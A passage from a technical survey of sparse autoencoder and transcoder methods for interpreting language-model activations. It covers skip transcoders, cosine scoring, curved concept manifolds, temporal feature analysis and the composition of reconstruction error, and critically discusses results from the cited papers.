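Sarawatula and Klindt explain the probing gain with a simulation that mixes two sparse features in two dimensions. The sparsest dictionary could point away from the true features before whitening but matched them afterward. When there are as many independent features as dimensions, whitening makes the feature directions perpendicular, which simplifies the search. Whitening can't do this for the thousands of overlapping features that superposition implies. None of the five measures counts dense latents, so the experiment doesn't show whether whitening changes their number.

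### A linear path beside a transcoder

Transcoders imitate an MLP instead of rebuilding an activation, and part of what an MLP does is close to linear. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, gave that part its own path. For an MLP input $x$, their skip transcoder predicts the MLP's output as

$$W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x + b_1) + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

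The matrix $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ starts at zero and has no limit on its rank. At Gemma 2 2B's width, it has about 5.3 million weights, 48 times as many as the rank-24 bypass. It can therefore carry any linear part of the MLP's computation, whether the input to that part is dense or sparse. If the MLP responds to a rare feature by writing a proportional amount along another direction, the matrix can do the same, and the transcoder needs no latent for that response. The skip path thus separates linear from nonlinear computation, which is a different division from dense and sparse.

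In Pythia-160M, replacing the MLP with a reconstruction that used 32 active latents raised the model's loss by 1.10% for an SAE, 1.23% for a transcoder and 0.73% for a skip transcoder. Paulo and colleagues also measured how often a language model, given an explanation of a latent, could tell which texts activate it. Accuracy was 70.2% for the SAE, 78.7% for the transcoder and 80.9% for the skip transcoder. Most of the gain in interpretability thus came from imitating the MLP, while the lower loss came from the skip path.

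On Gemma 2 2B, they compared only SAEs and skip transcoders. Loss rose by 1.60% with the SAE and 0.53% with the skip transcoder, and accuracy on the explanation test was 75.8% for the SAE and 79.6% for the skip transcoder. But the skip transcoder scored between 0.9 and 4 points lower on sparse probing at the three layers where both have scores. That is not very surprising, since a transcoder's latents need only describe what the MLP computes and can leave out other information in its input.

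Adding the skip path hardly changed how often latents fire, which is a reason to doubt that dense latents in transcoders mainly represent a linear map. Chen and Batson's examples, such as a feature for places where a sentence might end, could well require nonlinear computation.

McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders with and without a skip path for every layer of five Gemma 3 models. The skip path reduced reconstruction error at a given L0, including in cross-layer transcoders. They also built attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence one another and the model's next token. On the one prompt they show, fewer latents accounted for a given share of the influence when the transcoders had skip paths. This is weak evidence, and a smaller graph does not necessarily explain more, because it can trace an influence through $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ from one latent to another without showing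 what the matrix has computed.

Paulo and colleagues left a deeper analysis of the matrix to future work and suggested using singular value decomposition. This would express $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ as a list of paired input and output directions, ordered by strength. McDougall and colleagues do not interpret what their matrix learned. They include it partly because of cross-layer superposition, in which several layers contribute to one feature. The linear path can carry such a feature forward, so the latents only need to describe what is new.

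Paulo and colleagues also note that adding the identity matrix to $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ turns a skip transcoder into a model of the whole residual stream across the MLP. All the dense content already in the stream would then pass through the skip connection, so no latents would be needed to represent it.

### Scoring latents by direction

A transcoder in Gemma Scope 2 takes activations that RMSNorm has already scaled, while an SAE on the residual stream takes them at their original length, or norm. The SAE's encoder computes the inner product of the activation with each latent's weights, so doubling the activation doubles every score before the biases are added. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) argues that the SAE therefore wastes latents on the norm, which the next layer mostly discards. In its experiments, swapping the directions of two tokens' activations changed the model's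 output 219 times as much as swapping only their norms.

They replaced the inner product with

$$s_i(x) = e^b\,\lVert x_c\rVert^a \cos(x_c, w_i) + b_{\mathrm{enc},i}, \qquad x_c = x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$w_i$ is the encoder weight vector of latent $i$, scaled to unit length, and $b$ sets the overall scale. The score is an ordinary inner product up to that scale when $a = 1$, and depends only on direction when $a = 0$. The value of $a$ is learned during training, either once for the whole SAE or separately for each latent.

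Suppose one token has a norm of 100 and a cosine of 0.9 with some latent, and another has a norm of 1,000 and a cosine of 0.2. Ignoring the scale and biases, the inner products are 90 and 200, so BatchTopK would favour the second token although it matches the latent poorly. At $a = 0.26$, about the value learned for a shared exponent, the scores are 3.0 and 1.2.

On layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, SAEs with either scoring rule explained 77% of the variance. A single latent identified labelled concepts with 66.7% accuracy under inner-product scoring and 81.3% when each latent had its own exponent. Naihin and Stambler traced most of the difference to latents that the inner-product SAE never learned. Of its roughly 64,000 working latents, about 56,000 had no counterpart in the other SAE, and 86% of their activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the highest norms. Reweighting the loss to give tokens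 of every norm equal influence on training closed less than 7% of the gap, which suggests that the scoring rule is the cause.

Another of their findings is hard to reconcile with the equal explained variance. On the quarter of tokens with the highest norms, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the inputs. The error would then be at least 8.5 times as long as the input, and the squared error at least 72 times the input's squared length, which should push the overall explained variance far below zero. Naihin and Stambler point to the small variance within that quarter, but this does not reduce the error. The figures may come from different tokens or different ways of averaging. The probing gain is safer evidence because they repeated it with three training seeds.

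The gain depends heavily on the model. It was only 3.4 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B, which Naihin and Stambler attribute to the narrower residual stream. But Qwen3-1.7B is even narrower and gained 5.3 points on average, so width cannot fully explain the difference. How unevenly norms are distributed may also matter. Inner-product scoring did better on sentiment, and also at deep layers of models that use LayerNorm, an older form of normalisation that also subtracts the mean.

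Cosine scoring corrects for the norm, which is one signal present on every token. With 65,536 latents and an L0 of 80, the mean density is 0.12%, so most of the latents that responded to norm cannot have been dense. A dense direction that makes up much of the activation has a large cosine on every token, so it can still be selected under cosine scoring.

### Where the dense content ends up

The table includes the low-rank bypass and the older treatment of word vectors for comparison.

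| Treatment | Dense content | What the user receives | Explanation of the dense content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency penalty | Suppressed as dense latents, probably split among rarer ones | An SAE with few or no latents above 10% density | None |
| PCA whitening | Rescaled to the same variance as other directions | An SAE with a reversible transform | None |
| Skip transcoder | Linear effects on the MLP's output routed through a matrix | Sparse latents and a full matrix | None; left to future work |
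| Cosine scoring | Influence of the norm reduced; dense directions kept | An SAE with a different encoder | Tests of latents that respond to norm, but not of dense directions |
| Low-rank bypass | Routed through a few dimensions | An SAE and a narrow linear path | Geometry and ablation effects, but no meaning for individual directions |
| Removing top components | Deleted | Word vectors without their dominant directions | Partly linked to word frequency |

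## Curved structure and information that persists through a text

A frequency penalty, a bypass and whitening all treat a dense signal as a fixed direction whose strength changes from token to token. But the activations for some concepts lie along a curve, so no single direction represents them. Other information, such as the subject of a conversation, barely changes over hundreds of tokens. Sparse decomposition doesn't represent either kind well, even when it is active on only a minority of tokens in a corpus, because the method chooses a few independent directions separately for each token.

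### Concepts on a circle

In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for the seven days of the week lie on a ring. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) also found curved shapes for ages, years and temperatures, and a bowl-shaped surface for colours. They call such low-dimensional shapes manifolds. When they gradually moved an activation from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the model's predictions also shifted smoothly, so position on the ring affects what the model does.

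A concept's shape can be clearest in layers other than those where the concept matters most. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3 4B, the average activations for successive character positions in a line of text trace a spiral at layers 18 to 22. But the character-position subspace has a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5, where the positions are hard to tell apart.

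The unit circle is a simple example of what a sparse code loses on curved structure. Let each activation be a point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and let the dictionary have $m$ latents in evenly spaced directions, only one of which may be active at a time. The nearest latent is within an angle of $\pi/m$ of the activation. Even with the best coefficient, that latent misses the part of the activation perpendicular to its direction, so the code loses up to $\sin^2(\pi/m)$ of the squared length.

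| Code | Worst-case loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| One of 4 latents | 50% | 18.2% |
| One of 8 latents | 14.6% | 5.0% |
| One of 16 latents | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| One of 32 latents | 0.96% | 0.3% |
| Two dense coordinates | 0% | 0% |

Getting the worst-case error below 1% takes 32 latents, while the two numbers $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ give every point exactly. Four non-negative latents, one for each direction along the two axes, also give every point exactly if two can be active at once.

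The days of the week are seven points rather than a full circle, so seven latents could represent them without loss. Each latent would be easy to label, but Tuesday's position between Monday and Wednesday would appear only in the angles between the latents' decoder directions.

An SAE could learn only the four axis latents, but an L1 penalty favors adding more. At 45 degrees, two axis latents need values of 0.71 each, a total of 1.41, while one diagonal latent needs only 1. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves more generally that, if the penalty is small enough, adding any new direction inside a concept's subspace lowers the best attainable loss, even though the existing directions already span that subspace. The proof covers L1 penalties with ideal codes and does not extend to TopK.

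*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports consistent results from training experiments on a toy circle. SAEs with more latents (4, 8 and 24) divided the circle into smaller arcs, which lowered the loss slightly. In a real SAE, using latents this way might leave fewer for rarer features.

Dalili and Mahdavi also bound the number of latents that a curved concept needs. If a concept of length $t$ fills part of a sphere in a $d$-dimensional subspace, and only $k < d$ latents may represent it at once, then reconstructing it to within a distance $\varepsilon$ takes at least

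$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For the circle, $d = 2$ and $k = 1$, so the exponent is 1. Doubling the number of latents halves the distance and quarters the squared loss, as in the table. With six dimensions and one active latent the exponent is 5, and a tenfold smaller error multiplies the bound by 100,000. Once $k$ reaches $d$, the problem disappears and $d$ directions suffice.

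This threshold appeared in TopK SAEs trained on artificial data. Cutting L0 from 64 to 32 raised the number of latents that carried 90% of a 16-dimensional feature from about 32 to 647. For four-dimensional features, the number stayed near 8.

### Nearby points with different active latents

A code's support is the set of latents active in it. Lubana and colleagues prove that the codes of two nearby points must have different supports if the activations lie on a smooth manifold, the SAE may use no more latents than the manifold has dimensions there, and the reconstruction error is low. They call this support switching.

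On the circle with eight latents, a point that moves from 20 to 25 degrees crosses the midpoint between the latents at 0 and 45 degrees. The activation hardly changes, but the active latent switches from the one at 0 degrees to the one at 45. The circle is one-dimensional and each point has one active latent, so the switch results from curvature rather than from having too few active latents. A straight ray from the origin is also one-dimensional, but a single latent represents every point on it.

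Most SAEs allow dozens of active latents per token, far more than are needed to represent a ring. But the condition applies to the whole activation, which combines many concepts and whose intrinsic dimension grows as a text goes on. Lubana and colleagues therefore expect SAEs with a fixed number of active latents to lose more local structure in longer contexts.

The encoder also limits which regions of a manifold a latent can isolate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that ReLU and JumpReLU latents have flat boundaries, whereas a TopK latent is active in a union of pyramid-shaped regions and so separates concepts by angle.

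The difference matters when a concept varies in strength. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.92 fires on a 45-degree arc of the unit circle. If the same concept appears at strength 2, the latent fires on an arc of about 125 degrees. A TopK SAE that keeps the largest dot product would activate the same latent at either strength.

Hindupur and colleagues used F1 to measure how well latents detected artificial clusters. F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with both misses and false alarms. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored no more than 0.5 on the cluster that no flat boundary could isolate.

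Their own design, SpaDE, measures the distance from an activation to a set of learned points and lets the number of active latents vary. It scored 1 on the same cluster, although it sometimes split one cluster into several. SpaDE also relies on an assumption, that distance separates concepts, and its largest test used only 200 latents on ten classes of images.

### How trained SAEs cover a manifold

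Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the manifold and is active at every point on it, like the axis latents of the circle. In shattering, different latents cover separate regions. In dilution, many latents overlap and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

They prove that an ideal sparse code captures a manifold if the reconstruction error is low, the dictionary contains a group of latents that spans the manifold's subspace, and no two latents are too similar. For a ring in a plane, the cosine similarity between any two latents would have to be below 1/3. Real dictionaries break this similarity condition. Dalili and Mahdavi found clusters of latents in a Mistral-7B SAE linked by similarities of at least 0.5.

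To see which outcome occurs in practice, Bhalla and colleagues first mixed 48 artificial manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. TopK SAEs with 512 latents shattered the manifolds when very few latents could be active, captured them best at about four, and diluted them when more could be active.

They then trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 64 to 256 active latents per token. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of the shape the group reconstructed. Reconstruction stopped improving much only after they had added far more latents than the manifold had dimensions, which indicates dilution. In the manifold for calendar years, some latents fired on years with the same last digit, while others covered a decade.

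Dilution spreads the information out without destroying it. An SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve their geometry somewhere in its code, and Bhalla and colleagues argue that it can still be read from groups of latents. They compare the latents to neurons that each respond to a range of values and together encode the exact value. When they projected activations onto the span of just three latents for days or for colours, the continuous shape reappeared. Someone who only wants to detect mentions of Monday may still find one narrow latent more useful than a ring representing all the days.

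Finding the group is difficult in practice. Latents on opposite sides of a ring point in different directions and are rarely active together, so neither similar directions nor joint activity reliably links them. Bhalla and colleagues use an Ising model, a statistical model from physics, which gives every latent its own tendency to be active and every pair a coupling. A positive coupling, meaning that two latents tend to fire together, can indicate a shared manifold, and so can a negative one, meaning that they tend not to. Latents that fire on almost every token get a high individual tendency and weak couplings, so these dense latents do not link all the others together.

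The couplings correctly grouped latents for colours, days and temperatures where decoder similarity failed, though this test used only three latents per concept. Applied to a whole BatchTopK SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless regard it as a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the couplings.

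Curvature may also affect how much a larger dictionary helps. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) fitted scaling curves to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Measures of the activations' geometry predicted how fast error fell at each layer as the dictionary grew, including differences that depth alone did not explain.

### Latents with several dimensions

Dalili and Mahdavi build groups into the SAE, so they don't have to be assembled afterwards. In their subspace-aware sparse autoencoder, SASA, the dictionary consists of groups of $r$ directions. The encoder computes a vector of $r$ numbers for each group, keeps the $s$ groups with the longest vectors, and sets the others to zero. Within an active group, the numbers can be positive or negative and carry no sparsity penalty, so a group can represent a ring by its two coordinates. A nuclear-norm penalty discourages groups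 from using more dimensions than necessary.

The dictionary trained on GPT-2 Small has 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active per token. It therefore has 24,576 directions and uses 120 numbers per token, the same as the TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs it is compared with. The table shows the best result from those three SAEs on each measure.

| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
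|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Full absorption, first letters | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Mean absorption, concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Automated interpretability score | 88.4% | 83.2% |

Absorption measures how far unexpected latents take over the representation of a concept, and lower is better. The ten concept families are sets such as weekdays, countries and colours. The fourth row gives the accuracy of a classifier that identifies a member of a family, such as Tuesday, from either one group or up to six ordinary latents.

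The gain in naming members probably overstates SASA's advantage. Dalili and Mahdavi chose the ordinary latents by how well they detect the whole family, so a latent that fires only on Tuesday was less likely to be chosen. They also normalised the inputs to SASA but not to the ordinary SAEs, and Naihin and Stambler's results suggest that the length of activation vectors can affect what an SAE learns. Group size does seem to matter, because cutting it from six to two raised family absorption from 23.9% to 43.4%.

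However, SASA leaves about four times as much of the loss unrecovered as the best ordinary SAE does. Automated explanations also fit its groups less well, perhaps because one description has to cover several related values. Dalili and Mahdavi claimed in their first abstract that SASA matched or exceeded standard SAEs with about half the training tokens, but they omitted this claim from the revised abstract.

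In Mistral-7B, a single SASA group held all twelve months in a ring in calendar order. In a separate test, Dalili and Mahdavi removed a month group's subspace from the activations. On prompts that called for a month, the total probability of month names fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. On other prompts, adding a vector from the group raised that probability from 5.6% to 78.7%, while random vectors and vectors from a weekday group left it below 9%. The group therefore influences whether the model predicts a month next, but this test does not show that the model uses the order of the months within it.

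Groups help less than a bypass with dense signals. A 24-dimensional component that is active on every token would fill four of the 20 groups. That is a fifth of the budget, the same share as 24 of 120 ordinary latents. However, the signed coordinates would remove the need for opposed pairs of latents.

### Why the objective treats tokens as independent

The training loss for a text of $T$ tokens is a sum with a separate term for each token:

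$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\lVert x_t - Dz_t\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(z_t)\Big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $z_t$ its code, $D$ the dictionary and $\mathcal{R}$ the sparsity penalty. Lubana and colleagues interpret this sum as the negative logarithm of a probability. The squared errors correspond to how well the codes explain the activations, and the penalties to the prior, which is how plausible the codes are before anyone looks at the activations. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum of penalties into a product:

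$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(z_t)}$$

A joint probability of this form describes independent draws from a single distribution. Under this prior, 50 tokens about cooking would not make a cooking latent more likely to be active at the next token, and the expected number of active latents would be the same at token 5 as at token 500.

Codes can still be correlated under the prior. Each activation already contains information from earlier tokens, and ordinary SAEs learn context-binding latents that fire over long passages, even though the objective does not reward continuity. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found that after a latent fires, later activations stay aligned with its direction for longer in real documents than in sentences spliced from different documents. Adding the latents' earlier values to the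 reconstruction also reduced its error, but only when those values came from the same document.

Real activations also differ statistically from what the prior assumes. Their dimension grows over a text, and Lubana and colleagues found that correlations between activations depended on the tokens' positions as well as the distance between them.

They then projected each activation onto the span of the activations before it, and 500 tokens of context accounted for up to 80% of its variance. Some of this would occur without any shared context, because the span has up to 500 dimensions, a large part of a residual stream with a few thousand, and is likely to include the high-variance directions that all texts share. In GPT-2, for instance, Dalili and Mahdavi found that 256 fixed directions capture 74.5% of the variance. The rising dimension and the changing correlations are better evidence that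 context matters, because both are largely absent from artificial data with constant statistics.

### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new.

1. A linear map and a ReLU turn the current activation and all earlier ones into codes.
2. An attention layer compares the current code with the earlier ones and takes a weighted average of them. The result is the predictive code, $z_{p,t}$, which has no sparsity limit.
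3. The dictionary decodes $z_{p,t}$, and the method subtracts the result from $x_t$.
4. A TopK or BatchTopK encoder turns the remainder into a sparse novel code, $z_{n,t}$.

The reconstruction is $D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})$. The sparsity constraint applies only to the novel code $z_{n,t}$, so the independence assumption remains only for what is new at each token. The predictive code $z_{p,t}$ is not strictly a prediction, because the current activation helps to choose the weights in step 2. It contains the part of the current activation that can be expressed using earlier ones, which may be more than could be predicted from them alone.

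On Gemma 2 2B, the method explained 79% of the variance in web text, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. When Luo and colleagues tested it with 20 active latents in the sparse part, it explained 62% of the variance, compared with 73% for BatchTopK, and had 1.1 billion parameters to BatchTopK's 76 million. Its combined code had about 3,700 nonzero entries per token out of 16,384. Luo and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, but the parameter count and the density of the code follow from the rival method's design.

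The predictive code did much better than ordinary SAEs at showing structure across tokens:

- **Stories.** In 50 synthetic stories with marked events, predictive codes were much more similar within an event than across events. SAE codes showed little similarity between tokens even within one event.
- **Misleading sentences.** In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb. Predictive codes related the subject to the verb in much the same way as in an unambiguous version of the sentence, while SAE codes changed greatly.
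- **Conversations.** Paths through the predictive codes were smooth and separated the user's words from the assistant's. By a measure of how much a path twists, they scored about 2, against 25 to 30 for SAEs.
- **Relations learned from the prompt.** Gemma read a random walk on a small graph whose nodes were ordinary words. The predictive codes reproduced the shape of the graph. Replacing the code with that of another node changed the next-word predictions as expected for four of nine nodes, and no other code achieved this.

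Averaging produces some of the smoothness in the paths and some of the similarity between neighbouring codes, because a weighted average of earlier codes changes slowly whatever the text contains. The sentence test checks whether codes stay the same between two versions, which also favours codes that change slowly. A fairer baseline would average an ordinary SAE's codes over recent tokens.

Luo and colleagues tried such a baseline for a different purpose. They averaged the codes of a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, with weights that shrank by a tenth per token, then trained a classifier to identify the current subject in spliced exam questions. Averaging raised the classifier's AUC from 0.79 to 0.91. Ordinary SAE codes therefore contain a good deal of information about context that is hard to read from a single token's code. The graph experiment is the strongest evidence for Temporal Feature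 Analysis, because smoothness alone would not steer predictions to the right neighbours.

Other designs keep the whole code sparse at each token or close to it. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides the latents into high-level and low-level groups, and trains the high-level ones to be similar at adjacent tokens and different between texts. Luo and colleagues instead give each latent a memory. At each token, the decoder uses a weighted average of the latent's previous value and its new sparse activation. Training sets the weight on the previous value, called the persistence, separately for each latent. On Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was as good as with BatchTopK, and the slowest 1% of latents identified the subject with an AUC of 0.80. However, the memories are fairly short. One of the slow latents the paper lists has a persistence of 0.918, so its stored value halves about every eight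 tokens. When such a latent carries information for hundreds of tokens, the language model's activations must keep reactivating it.

### Predictable from context and confined to a few directions

The predictive code and the low-rank component that Deng and colleagues route through a bypass both accompany a sparse code, but they are dense for different reasons. The low-rank component uses the same few directions in every text, while the predictive code can use any dictionary direction that was already active earlier in the same text.

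A restaurant's name in a long review is predictable after its first few mentions, but the direction that represents it may be inactive in almost every other document. The name would therefore belong in the predictive code rather than in a 24-dimensional bypass. By contrast, some of the latents that track the first letter of the next token are dense, but that letter can change at every token. Position in the text is both dense and predictable.

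Lubana and colleagues found low-rank attention patterns in the predictive part, and narrowing the attention layer barely affected reconstruction. But this low rank describes how tokens within one text relate to each other, and two texts could each have a low-rank pattern in entirely different directions. The finding is therefore little evidence about whether a single small subspace would serve for all texts.

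There appears to be no published measurement of how far the two parts overlap. One result suggests that the answer will depend on how researchers measure overlap. On web text, the predictive part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 17% of the variance, compared with 66% for the novel part. A component that is long but varies little probably consists largely of the average activation, which in some models lies close to the first principal component. Comparing lengths could therefore show a large overlap that comes mostly from a constant. A better test would subtract the average at each position, then measure how much of the remaining variation in the bypass's subspace the predictive code explains.

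## What the reconstruction error contains

The reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, is the part of an activation that is missing from the SAE's reconstruction. It doesn't include the signal that dense latents carry. These latents fill slots on most tokens, which is inefficient, but their signal still reaches the reconstruction. Researchers often call the error "dark matter", although the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the term covers several quantities. These include the share of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, and how much of a model's computation, traced through a graph of latents, passes through the error rather than the latents.

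The first principal component shows why the two problems need separating. In several models, SAEs spread it over dozens of unstable latents, yet Delisle and Tan found that less than 0.3% of the total error lies along it. Reconstructing this component well can make an SAE look far more complete than it is. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of all variance, nearly all of which lies along the first component, but they leave 33% of the variance outside that component unexplained. Across the models tested, that figure ranged from 12% to 33%.

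### Splitting the error with a regression

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of the error a linear map could predict from the activation. They fitted a matrix $b$ by least squares, along with a constant term:

$$b^* = \arg\min_b\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert b\,x - (x - \hat{x})\rVert_2^2$$

The prediction $b^*x$ is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. The map $b^*$ was fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, it explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the reconstruction error.

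A missing feature produces linear error. Suppose a feature has strength $w$ along a unit direction $d$, perpendicular to everything else, and the dictionary has no latent for it. The error is then $wd = (dd^\top)x$, which is linear in the activation $x$. If the dictionary does have a latent for $d$, with a JumpReLU threshold of 1, the error is nonlinear. At $w = 0.5$ the latent stays off and the error is $0.5d$, but at $w = 3$ the error is zero, and no linear map gives both results. Curved concepts also cause mostly nonlinear error. For a circle covered by four latents, one active at a time, the regression would predict only 18% of the error.

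The shortening of reconstructions does not by itself explain the linear error. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, and an error of $0.1x$ is linear in the activation $x$. If this were the only cause, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but Engels and colleagues found a value of about 0.5.

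They propose that the error has three sources: features the dictionary lacks, a dense term, and mistakes the SAE introduces in features it has learned. On their account, the first two make up most of the linear error and the third makes up most of the nonlinear error. To check this, they used an SAE's own outputs as artificial activations, so they knew the true latents. They added noise to these activations to represent the dense term, and to the reconstructions to represent the SAE's mistakes. The regression's estimates of the two correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. The method failed on sums of random vectors, so it relies on real activations resembling SAE outputs in ways that are hard to verify.

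Engels and colleagues define their dense term as whatever a low-dimensional linear subspace cannot represent, such as Gaussian noise, so a rank-24 bypass could not capture it. This term is different from the dense component that Deng and colleagues study.

### What remains as SAEs grow

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2025, journal version) fits curves to the error of Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with an L0 of about 60. An SAE with $W$ latents leaves a share of about $0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$ of the variance unexplained. The nonlinear part of that share stays near 0.122 at every width. The table gives the shares of activation variance that these fits imply.

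| Latents | Total error | Linear, shrinks with width | Linear, remains | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| 131,072 | 25.1% | 6.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| No limit | 18.6% | 0% | 6.4% | 12.2% |

Engels and colleagues attribute the part of the error that shrinks as SAEs grow to features that smaller SAEs lack. If the trend continues, going from a million latents to infinitely many would remove only about a seventh of the remaining error. Larger SAEs also have high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

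The last row is an extrapolation. The nonlinear part is flat only in the middle layers. At other layers it seems to fall somewhat as width increases, and it falls when L0 rises. The cause of the floor is unknown. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that curved concepts do not by themselves prove that any error would remain in the limit.

Some features may stay in the error even when training works perfectly. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary can leave out a feature that varies widely while each latent is off, but it cannot entirely leave out a feature that occurs only alongside one it already contains. If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, the optimal "dog" latent includes part of the "labrador" direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular.

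### Whether the two parts differ in kind

Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear part of the error left by a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, and another on the nonlinear part. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of that error's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the SAE trained on linear error. Automated explanations were also about five percentage points more accurate for the latents of the SAE trained on linear error.

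These gaps are modest, and the definition of linear error may explain some of them. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, any linear map of it is also a sparse sum, with the same coefficients and transformed directions. An SAE should therefore fit linear error fairly well, whether or not that error consists of missing features.

The nonlinear part of the reconstruction error affects the model's loss. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction, the loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part they added.

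The one-pass encoder is probably not the main cause of the nonlinear part, although it can miss a code that a search would find. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy search that builds up the code step by step. Total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed. The remaining possible causes are the dictionary itself and the limit on active latents.

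*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) suggests that some of the missing features cannot be read from the activation by any linear map. Its SAE selects latents one at a time, choosing each from the residual the earlier ones leave, so a later latent can depend nonlinearly on the original activation. Unlike gradient pursuit on a finished dictionary, this method trains the dictionary for the sequential search.

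Some of what an SAE's reconstruction misses can be predicted from the components that feed into the layer. At layer 20, SAE reconstructions of those components predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error.

### Training on a single domain

If a general SAE lacks latents for specialised features, training on specialised text should reduce the linearly predictable error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 activations of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 195,000 medical questions and answers. On medical text, these SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs, and a linear map predicted less of their error.

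The medical SAEs' latents were also more specific than Gemma Scope's. They include latents for infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur, while the Gemma Scope examples on the same kind of text include latents for the word "often" and forms of "get". The explanations of these selected examples all predicted latent activity well, with F1 scores above 0.9, but the medical latents scored higher in the wider automated evaluation.

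O'Neill and colleagues conclude that their medical SAEs leave a smaller and more purely nonlinear error. But they report a higher nonlinear score for these SAEs, and they define that score as a share of the activation's total variance, not of the error. Taken literally, this means the nonlinear error grew, and the total error fell only because the linear error shrank by more. The dataset also favours a specialised SAE, because about 94% of the examples come from one collection of exam questions, in a uniform format that Gemma Scope's SAEs were not trained on.

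Dorrell's theory suggests that an SAE trained on web text similarly lacked structure useful for code. When he checked the SAE against his conditions for an optimal dictionary, the clearest violations came from latents that respond to formatting or byte-level patterns in web text but to whitespace in code.

At least some of a general SAE's reconstruction error consists of features that another sparse dictionary can represent. *Domain-specific SAEs*, a 2024 post, compared training an SAE directly on a domain, fine-tuning a general SAE, and training a second SAE on what the general one missed. Direct training and fine-tuning best preserved the model's predictions. The second SAE found rarer latents that were less similar to those already in the general dictionary, and human raters in a blind test judged them to be of higher quality.

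### Converting a rise in loss into training compute

The "loss recovered" score tends to make SAEs look better than they are because its baseline is so poor. A stricter comparison is to estimate how much training compute would produce a model that predicts as badly as the one with the SAE inserted.

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in compute. Suppose a family of models follows the curve

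$$L = 1.7 + 0.8\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{-0.15}$$

where $C_0$ is the compute used to train the model under study. That model has a loss of 2.5 nats, and one trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss of 2.83. An SAE that raises the loss by 0.33 nats therefore cancels the benefit of 90% of the compute. If deleting the activation raises the loss to 12.5 nats, the same SAE scores 97% on loss recovered.

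The same rise in loss is equivalent to losing a larger share of training compute in a better model, because that model's loss is closer to the floor of 1.7 nats. On this curve, a rise of 0.2 nats makes the original model equivalent to one trained with 23% of its compute. For a model that starts at 2.1 nats, the same rise is equivalent to training with 7% of its compute.

In the best-known measurement, recounted by O'Neill and colleagues, inserting an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. In 2024, one researcher informally guessed that for most other SAEs the equivalent figure was 1% to 10%, or less.

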